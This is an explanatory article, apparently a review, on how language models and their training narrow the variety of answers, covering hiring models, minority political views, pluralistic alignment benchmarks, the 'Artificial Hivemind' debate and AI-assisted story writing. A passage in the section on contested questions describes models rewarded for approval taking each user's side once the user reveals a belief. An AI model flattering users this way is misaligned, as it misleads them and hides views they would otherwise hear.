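**Accountability.** A rejected applicant can't learn much from losing a lottery, and a manager could repeat the draw until a favourite wins. An employer can prevent repeated draws by fixing the odds in advance and recording a single draw. An auditor can then check the scores and the odds separately. A model whose scores vary by accident is harder to audit, because the auditor would have to run it many times to tell bias from noise. A consistent model with a recorded lottery is therefore better than an inconsistent model, even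 though both leave something to chance.

The auditor would still need to examine each position separately. Across all pymetrics applications, no racial group's pass rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, the usual American threshold for investigating discrimination. But Black applicants' pass rate fell below that threshold in 10.6% of the positions analyzed.

**Perceived fairness.** People may reject a lottery even if it is accurate and well documented. In a survey in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), participants strongly disliked using random choice to settle disagreements between equally good models, and were more comfortable with a more complex model. This may be because people expect machine learning to find the best applicant, so a lottery seems too crude.

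A more complex approach is to combine several models into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, employers who all used the average of many independent scores hired better people than employers who each used their own score. But if the shared average underrates an applicant, every employer still makes the same mistake.

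## Contested questions: what happens to minority views

Suppose 70% of a population supports a new tax and 30% opposes it, and a randomly chosen user asks a model whether the tax is a good idea. If the model always supports the tax, it agrees with the user 70% of the time. If it supports the tax in 70% of its answers and opposes it in the other 30%, it agrees with the user only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that supports the tax with probability q agrees with a random user at a rate of

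0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, when the minority view has disappeared.

Training that rewards approval therefore pushes a model to drop the minority view. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of users who agree with it, 0.7 for supporting the tax and 0.3 for opposing it, and the model starts with answers in the same proportions. Under the formula for preference training in the first section, a penalty weight of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of support over opposition by e⁴, from 7:3 to about 127:1. Opposition falls from 30% of answers to 0.8%.

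Pretraining, by contrast, would tend to preserve the 70 to 30 split in a model that learned from text written by this population. As with factual answers, the pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the text.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The tax example leaves out answers that give both views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent different views. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers to a question its Overton window, a term borrowed from politics.

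| Kind of pluralism | What the model does when asked about the tax | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the case for and the case against in one response | May give a weak view the same weight as a strong one |
| Steerable | Argues from whichever perspective the user asks for | May reduce a group to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Supports the tax in 70% of responses and opposes it in 30% | Someone must choose the population, and the model repeats its harmful opinions too |

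A model can include a range of views in each response while varying little from one response to the next. If it gives both sides of the tax debate every time, its responses are nearly identical, but every user sees the minority view.

### Whose opinions models give

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. In the two model families where it could compare base and post-trained versions, the post-trained models resembled Americans less.

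Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 models. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance from American respondents was 0.36 to 0.43 for the base models and 0.41 to 0.56 for the post-trained ones, and it was higher after post-training in every family. But Japanese respondents, at a distance of 0.26, were closer to Americans than any of the base models were.

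These tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice among fixed options may differ from what it writes to a user. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested written responses. They took 200 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues. Five models answered them, and 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four issues and rated one response on each. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a score from 0 to 1.

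Raters on the more liberal side of each issue gave higher average scores to the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, with an average of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side. Grok 4.1 was nearly even (0.61 and 0.60), but only because its liberal leanings on some issues, such as abortion, cancelled out its conservative leanings on others, such as deportation. A model with an average gap near zero can therefore still favor one side on individual issues.

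### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Some social scientists use models in place of people, for example to try out a survey before paying for respondents. Narrowing is an error here. If people actually split 70 to 30 on a tax and every simulated respondent supports it, the survey's result is wrong.

A model can reproduce a population's split of opinion and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose we ask 100 people twice whether they support a tax. If 70 firmly support it and 30 firmly oppose it, everyone gives the same answer both times. If all 100 are unsure and each has a 70% chance of expressing support each time, about 58 will repeat their answer. Both groups split about 70 to 30, but only the first contains people who disagree with one another. A model sampled 100 times at a high temperature resembles the second group.

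*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025), a study published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, tested for this difference. In one experiment, people had twice chosen which of 88 colours they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", so the researchers could compare the variation within each person's choices to the variation between people. In another, people had judged which animals or politicians were more alike. The researchers then used ten open models to simulate populations doing the same tasks.

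No model came close to human diversity overall, though a few without preference training reached the human level on some similarity judgments. Models with preference training were mostly at least as uniform as their counterparts without it. Gemma was an exception in the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt produced more variety than raising the temperature or describing a persona, but this variety is a poor substitute for real differences because random text has nothing to do with why people disagree.

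Training on survey results works better. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reproduce the share of Americans who chose each answer in opinion polls. Jo measured how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution. On questions not used in training, this distance averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards.

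The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature can't change which answers are more likely than others. If a model supports the tax 95% of the time, a temperature of about 3.5 produces the correct 70 to 30 split. But if it opposes the tax 95% of the time, no temperature can make it support the tax more often than it opposes it.

A model can have the right amount of variety and still misrepresent people's views. If 70% of people support the tax and a model opposes it 70% of the time, two responses from the model will match 58% of the time, the same rate as in the population, even though the model has swapped the majority and minority views. The collision ratio that Skobelev and colleagues brought close to 1 with survey data can't detect this error, but Jo's distance can.

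Training a model to match a population's answers may also have side effects. Jo trained another version on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most common responses to open questions. Its answers became closer to people's, but it could no longer do creative tasks. How well training on one political topic carried over to another depended on how closely people's opinions on the two were related. Both results come from one very small model, so a researcher who wants to simulate a population would still need to check the model against real answers.

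### Whether one response can hold the missing views

For people who want advice or information, a loss of variety between responses matters less if each response covers several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training has both effects: responses vary less, but each one covers several views. They compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five responses to each.

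On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two responses rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. The chat model's responses were 11 times as long. The researchers had GPT-4 label each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses gave one side, while the chat model's responses shifted strongly towards "both" and were much more consistent.

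Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information that the chat model had lost. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat response. Base responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful, while the content of helpful ones was mostly covered by the chat response. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing bad responses and combining good ones.

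The evidence is good for common views and weaker for rare ones. A view that the base model gives 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of appearing in five responses, so the test would usually miss its loss. The test also can't detect views that the base model never gives. A "both" label means only that a response includes two sides, and some questions have more than two. On other questions, such as the one about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, giving both sides is a fault.

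Later evidence from human participants is less favourable to assistants. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on questions about politics, religion, work and family. Participants also voted on one another's statements and rated how well responses from eight models represented their views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if the group rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

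On average, a response covered 39% of the views on a question, or two or three out of about six. Taking the best response for each view from all eight models raised the share to 69%. A user who consulted several models could therefore find views that any one of them left out, but would still miss nearly a third even with all eight.

Responses sometimes missed even the most popular view. When the researchers weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the average score was 0.48, lower than the 0.52 a model would have scored by covering only the most popular view on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes it harder for the group's average rating to reach 4. The tax example simplifies what happens in real models, where the raters used in training may not share the opinions of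 the wider population.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or earlier, but the newer Olmo 3 models also gave fewer distinct answers to contested prompts after post-training.

Models also covered a smaller range of views once a user revealed their own belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Rewarding models for user approval encourages this. If users say whether they support the tax, a model can agree with all of them by always taking their side. Both views still appear across the population, but each user hears only the one they already held.

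### Whether users approve of balanced responses

If people prefer responses that agree with them, a developer could lose users by making its model's responses balanced. Stray and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 write three more responses to each question. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows the average approval scores for these responses and for GPT-5.4's default response. The last two columns apply the scores to populations split 70 to 30.

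| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average if 70% are conservative | Average if 70% are liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The balanced response has the highest average approval in both populations. Compared with arguing only the majority's case, it lowers approval by 0.06 points among the majority but raises it by 0.21 among the minority. On these figures, arguing only the majority's case would have the higher average only if the majority made up more than about 78% of the population. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't have to remove minority views, as long as the model can put several views in one response and the raters come from both sides.

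But if 70% of raters are liberal, the default response scores 0.68, almost as high as the balanced one. Training on that group's ratings would do little to correct the model's liberal lean.

Balance is also unpopular on some issues, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. A developer that wants balance on such issues can't rely on approval ratings to produce it.

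### Training a model to cover more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model mainly for how many views its response includes from a list of reference views for each question. Each view in the response can match only one reference view, so the model can't increase its reward by rewording the same point. They also give a smaller reward when the views differ from one another.

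The trained Qwen model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 out of 100 on an automatic test of how well responses expressed the reference views. When the prompt simply asked for several perspectives, the same model scored 27.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, training raised the Qwen model's coverage from 0.34 to 0.43, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.44. The smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the kind of views in the training data.

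Without the reward for distinct views, a smaller model's responses kept getting longer during training but didn't cover more. When that reward was as large as the one for coverage, nearly all the views were distinct, but the score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7, because views can differ from one another without representing what people think.

The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can appear more pluralistic by generating more views, including ones that nobody holds. If real people hold six views on a question and a response lists those six plus six that nobody holds, it has perfect coverage, but half of its views are unsupported. The review also points out that the result depends on who proposed the reference views and who judged them reasonable. In the study by Fu and colleagues, a language model wrote the reference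 views and people reviewed them. A minority view that the model omitted could be missing from both the training data and the test.

### Which facts and claims disappear

Models can also leave out lesser-known facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and historical figures from 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic.

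Newer releases made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models are steadily losing knowledge. But every model still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more of their training text.

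The researchers did not check whether the claims were true, and a false claim adds as much variety as a true one. Some of the web's greater variety could therefore be misinformation, and the larger models' answers could be narrower partly because they are more accurate.

One study took topics tied to eight countries and matched language models' claims about them to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims that matched the English articles were significantly more varied than those that matched the local ones. For the other three, there was no significant difference. A person who asks in English about another country's history is therefore more likely to get the account written in English than the one written by that country's own people.

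Giving the models web pages to draw on increased the variety of their claims, especially for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The increase was larger where the search results were more varied. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have left out sources from some countries. To include those sources, a developer would have to search more widely and in more languages, because changing how the model samples its answers wouldn't add them.

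### Whether an adviser's stance should vary

This doesn't mean that a model should take political positions at random. A user who asks once about the tax and gets the 30% answer hears only one side, just as they would from a model that always supported the tax. They also can't tell that another user got the opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

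Random variation protects the population's mix of opinions. Experiments cited by Stray and colleagues found that conversations with models can change political attitudes, even when nobody intends to persuade, and so can writing suggestions. Suppose each response persuades 5% of the users who disagree with it, and everyone asks about the tax once.

If the model always supports the tax, 1.5% of the population switches to the majority side in the first round, and after ten rounds the minority has shrunk from 30% to 18%. If the model answers in proportion to public opinion, 1.05% of the population switches in each direction, and the split stays at 70 to 30. But 2.1% of people have then changed their minds because of which answer they happened to get, more than the 1.5% who switch when the model always supports the tax. Giving everyone the same answer, with both cases made equally well, could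 leave the split unchanged without making anyone's opinion depend on chance.

Developers have mostly aimed for consistent balance. In July 2025, the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have used their own neutrality tests to tune their models. Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Yet the liberal side rated Llama 4 Maverick's default responses 0.70 on average, while the conservative side rated them 0.59.

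Stray and colleagues criticize the companies for disclosing little about their test methods, not using human ratings, and considering only whether a model leans liberal or conservative. The last limitation matters most for minority views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct views on gun control among their participants, so a response that gave equal space to one liberal and one conservative view could pass a test of political slant and still leave out the other four.

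## Open-ended prompts: do different models give the same answer?

A user who finds one model's ideas repetitive can try another, but this helps only if the second model gives different answers. When researchers asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto may suit a page, but it's of little use if a competing page has the same one.

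Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected this and many similar examples in *Artificial Hivemind*. From people's conversations with GPT-4, they gathered 26,070 English requests with many possible good answers, such as hypothetical questions and requests for stories or product descriptions. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, sampling 50 responses per request from each model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main results cover 25 of the models.

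### How the similarity score works

As in the study of the Olmo models, a separate model (an embedding model) turned each response into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two responses with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

Vectors at right angles score 0 and vectors that point the same way score 1. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and score 0.8. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two responses share 80% of their content.

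For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity scores of all 1,225 pairs of the 50 responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. For responses from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Pairs of responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A shop that switched from one model to the other would still have product descriptions similar to its competitors'.

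The researchers also tried a sampling method called min-p at a temperature of 2. It drops any token whose probability is too far below that of the most probable one, which should allow more variety without letting in nonsense. Even so, 61.2% of pairs of responses from the same model had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and that rewording the prompt did increase measured variety.

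### Automatic judges and equally popular answers

If people like several answers equally well, preference training could in principle keep them all. Jiang and colleagues tested whether automatic scores like those used in training would allow this. They took 50 of the requests and, for each one, collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 human judgments of each of 10 response pairs. People often disagreed about which response was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on the probability each model assigned to the response), six reward models and four language models acting as judges.

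All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less closely when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's score is the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.86 with them. If the responses are of similar quality and the ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.55.

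Disagreement also makes the human average less certain. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives the 25 ratings for one response from this data set, an explanation of a linear graph. They had a mean of 3.20 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.26, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.25. A judge's score could differ from the mean by that much without being wrong.

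These errors still matter because preference training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. If several companies used similar reward models, their language models could all end up favouring the same answer, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

### One main metaphor for time, or two

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of 1,250 metaphors for time from 25 models. Jiang and colleagues describe a large cluster in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second cluster.

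The plot reduces each vector to two numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots with responses from 15 mostly newer models, the two numbers captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so responses that were far apart in the full data could appear close together. Various clustering methods produced more than two groups, but the number varied widely with the method and its settings.

They therefore had Claude Fable 5 read the responses and record what each one compared time to, which doesn't depend on embeddings. They did the same with responses from 43 open models, using data the original researchers had shared with them. The table shows the share of responses that included each comparison.

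| Image of time | 15 models, all responses | 15 models, responses with one metaphor | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because 132 of the 750 responses offered a choice of metaphors. Nearly all the rarer images came from these responses, and only five of the 15 models produced them. Among responses with a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common images would give. The correction therefore makes the models' answers look more concentrated than originally described, with one dominant image and no second main one.

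Language models did almost all of this labelling and checking. In a blind check of whether each response included a river, a second reader agreed with the labels on all 100 responses from the newer models and on 98 of 100 from the original study.

Metaphors for time are also unusually uniform. In samples of 100 metaphors for each of 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of metaphors for time and 72% for change, but only 24% for hope and 23% for nature. Users may therefore find it much easier to get a fresh metaphor for nature than for time.

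Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026 and slightly softened its wording. The earlier version said the time metaphors revealed "the depth of" the Artificial Hivemind. The revised version drops those words but still describes a secondary cluster around the weaver metaphor.

### What different ideas score

Two responses to unrelated requests have low similarity scores because they share no topic or vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a better baseline is the similarity of two responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. They measured this on the original study's responses, using clustering to separate the ideas for 50 requests and Claude Fable 5 to label the idea in each response for 15 requests. The median similarity of response pairs with different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70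 with labelling. The table compares these pairs with the original study's pairs from the same model.

| Pairs of responses to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by labels | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two responses express the same idea. But pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the baseline explains only part of the similarity.

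The baseline could also be too high. It comes from model responses, and if all models write in a similar style, that style raises the scores even of responses with different ideas. The comparison treats this shared style as normal, though a reader may see it as a loss of variety. Responses to unrelated requests scored almost the same whether they came from one model (0.111) or two (0.109), so style alone adds little across topics. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't tell how much it adds within a topic.

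Average similarity also hides how the responses differ. Suppose every pair in one set of responses scores 0.80 because all of them are loose rewordings of one idea. In another set, 80% of the responses share an idea and score 0.86 with one another, while the rest all have different ideas and every other pair scores 0.70. The average for a large set of this kind is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.36 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80

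The two sets have the same average, but a user who asked the second model several times could find a new idea. Across 15 requests, similarity predicted only moderately well whether two responses shared an idea (median AUROC 0.73).

People can also see differences that the score doesn't reflect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, an embedding model gave two explanations of a linear graph a similarity of 0.852, but three people gave the pair an average of 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. The explanations contained incompatible definitions, which matters a great deal to a student. This single pair was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the score is misleading.

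Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models in another way. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 responses from the 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the 50 would come from one model if each model's responses resembled only its own, and from about 22 if they were drawn at random. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but neither study measured the figure for 25 truly varied writers.

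### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for answers that a program can match exactly. Parikh asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees or cheeses, and to pick any word. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times, each time in a new conversation.

Across all the models, "oak" made up 95% of the answers when the prompt asked for a tree, and "hammer" made up 95% when it asked for a tool. One answer made up at least 80% of the total for 28 of the 96 prompts, and the median share of the top answer was 58%. Answers varied most when the prompt asked for a virtue, with "honesty" making up 23%. When the models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

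None of these figures depends on a similarity score or a threshold. Oak was still the first choice in 95% of replies without the one-word instruction, so that instruction doesn't explain the result for trees. But the test can't show whether two models would write similar stories about an oak.

Models don't simply choose the most common words. Of the 122 words they picked, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text. If they had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. Small or unusual models didn't cause the concentration either. The top answer had a larger share among the 87 models from major companies (64%) than among the other 18 (56%).

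Asking several models therefore adds little variety to this kind of answer. If a user asks three randomly chosen models for a tree, the chance that all three name the oak is about 0.95³, or 86%. Models that don't give the most common answer also tend to give the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

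Most users lose nothing if a model names the oak when asked for a tree. But Toyota made up 94% of the answers for car brands, and if such answers influence what people buy, other manufacturers could lose customers.

Parikh also measured how unusual each model's answers were. An answer scores −log₂ p, where p is its share of all the other models' answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer with a 50% share scores 1 bit, and one with a 1% share scores 6.6. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Users of these models may therefore get more unusual answers by switching reasoning off.

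The results also bear on whether post-training creates convergence or reveals it. In one OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the other models' most common answer rose from 23% before post-training to 54% after imitation, then changed little in later training. But the base model already ranked that answer above the other popular ones in 68% of categories, and imitation didn't increase this figure. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that imitation mostly strengthens existing tendencies. "Serendipity" is harder to explain this way, because the base model never gave it in 199 attempts, yet it was the most common answer after imitation, at 14%.

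### Comparisons with people

People have favourite answers too. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where several of the *Artificial Hivemind* researchers work, introduced the study by suggesting that ten people might write ten unique metaphors about time, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a group of people might favour it as well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

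For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American students in a study published in 2004. The students had listed as many examples of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first example on each list. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Among the students, 31% listed oak as their first tree, so the chance that three randomly chosen students would all do so is 3%, compared with 86% for the models.

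Models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The students' answers were much more concentrated than the models' in one category, countries, where 66% of students named the United States. A more diverse group of people would probably have given more varied answers. The students also had a different task, since they listed many examples and the models chose one.

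For longer answers, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared responses from 23 open models with volunteers' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from a public data set in which several volunteers had answered each one. The average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. A user would therefore get more variety by switching models than by asking the same one again, but less than by asking another person.

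The researchers checked the same-model result without embeddings by counting the four-character sequences that two responses shared. Of all the sequences in two responses, 27.5% appeared in both when one model wrote the responses, compared with 13.3% when two people did. Cutting every response to 500 characters barely changed the gap. But this check compares one model with several people, and a single person might also repeat themselves if asked the same question 50 times.

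The comparison between different models and different people is fairer, but the researchers made it with only one embedding model and only on full-length answers. The models' responses averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, which could account for some of the difference. In a similar case in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and language models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers were longer and typically covered four themes, while people's covered one. The models' answers also scored as more similar to one another (0.535 compared with 0.347). Answers that each cover several themes have more chances to overlap, so more complete answers can score as more similar.

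Davey and colleagues also found that models' answers were generally more uniform, relative to people's, in languages the models translated better. In Basque, models' answers varied more from one another than people's did. Some very small models seemed varied in languages other than English only because their text was incoherent, so not all of the extra variety was useful.

There is strong evidence that models concentrate heavily on one answer for one-word categories and for metaphors about time, because exact matching and labels both show it without embeddings. It is less certain how much more concentrated they are than people. Parikh's figures suggest that the top answer is about twice as dominant among models as it was among one group of students. For longer answers, Davey and colleagues had only about three human answers per prompt and tested no commercial models. To measure the difference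 for a prompt such as the metaphor about time, researchers would need many answers from people known not to have used a language model.

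## Story writing: better single works, more similar collections

A language model's tendencies can also narrow what people write with its help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people in Britain who were not selected for writing skill. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24 about an adventure in a randomly chosen setting: the open seas, the jungle or another planet.

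Ninety-five of the writers worked alone. Another 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the remaining 98 could ask for up to five. They could read the ideas but not copy and paste them. About 88% of the writers with access to GPT-4 asked for at least one idea.

A separate group of 600 people rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had received help. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score reflects how well the story suited its audience, whether it could become a book and whether a publisher would want it. The table shows how scores differed from those of people who worked alone.

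| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.21 points (5.4%) | +0.31 points (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | +0.19 points (3.7%) | +0.45 points (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (out of 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The gains are modest. With up to five ideas, average novelty rose from about 3.8 to just over 4.1 out of 9. Readers also found these stories more enjoyable and better written, though no funnier.

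The less creative writers benefited most. Before the task, everyone listed ten words as different from one another as possible, and a program scored how far apart the meanings were. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written. High scorers' stories were already good and barely changed. This would make sense if GPT-4's ideas were better than an average person's but no better than a talented person's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that pattern for tests of creative thinking in general.

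### What the similarity figure means

Doshi and Hauser scored each story by the cosine similarity between its embedding vector and the average vector of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Among stories by people who worked alone, the least and most typical scored 8.10 points apart. The increase of 0.87 points is 10.7% of that range, and the increase of 0.72 is 8.9%.

The 10.7% figure means that the average story moved closer to the middle of its group by about a tenth of the distance between the oddest and the most typical unaided story. It doesn't mean that the stories shared 10.7% more content or that one in ten was a copy. The percentage could also change easily, because the range depends on just two stories. If the oddest one were missing, the range would shrink and the percentage would rise, even though the other stories were the same.

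Similarity to an average is also not the same as similarity between two stories. In a large group where every pair has a similarity of s, each story's similarity to the average is about √s. Suppose pairs of unaided stories score 0.81, so that each story scores 0.90 against the average. An increase of 0.87 points raises the score against the average to 0.9087, which corresponds to a rise in pairwise similarity from 0.81 to 0.826. Someone comparing two of the stories would probably not notice the difference.

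Stories written with up to five ideas were rated higher than stories written with one, with no sign of a greater loss of variety. Similarity increased slightly less with up to five ideas, but that could be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.24.

The writers stayed close to the ideas they saw. Their stories scored over 4 points higher for similarity to their own GPT-4 idea than unaided stories did for similarity to a randomly chosen idea on the same topic. Staying close to the ideas would make the stories more alike only if the ideas were themselves similar. GPT-4 received the same prompt for each topic, so writers on the same topic were all building on samples from one output distribution.

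### Why writers can't see the loss

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose 100 writers publish in the same magazine. A tool adds 0.3 points to the rating of its user's story, but each writer who uses it lowers every story's rating by 0.005 points because the stories feel more familiar. A writer who adopts the tool gains 0.295 points, whatever the others do. If all 100 adopt it, each story gains 0.3 points and loses 0.5, for a net loss of 0.2, yet a writer who gave up the tool alone would lose another 0.295. The two employers who share a hiring program are in the same position.

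The experiment measured the individual gain and the increase in similarity, but not whether the similarity harms readers, so it doesn't prove that the dilemma exists. Each evaluator saw only two stories on each topic, from a random mix of writers with and without help. A plot that seems novel there might seem stale to someone who has read fifty like it, so the 8.1% gain in novelty could shrink if everyone used the tool.

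Writers with access to GPT-4 rated their own stories no differently from writers without it, so they didn't notice the improvement that readers saw. A company that surveyed its users about their satisfaction, or tracked how often they came back, would learn even less about how much their stories resembled other people's.

How much the loss matters depends on what someone needs the stories for. A pupil who needs one decent story is better off with the tool. An editor who picks the best ten of 300 submissions has a narrower range to choose from and less to gain, because Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the tool's ideas helped the most creative people write better stories.

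### What the combined experiments show

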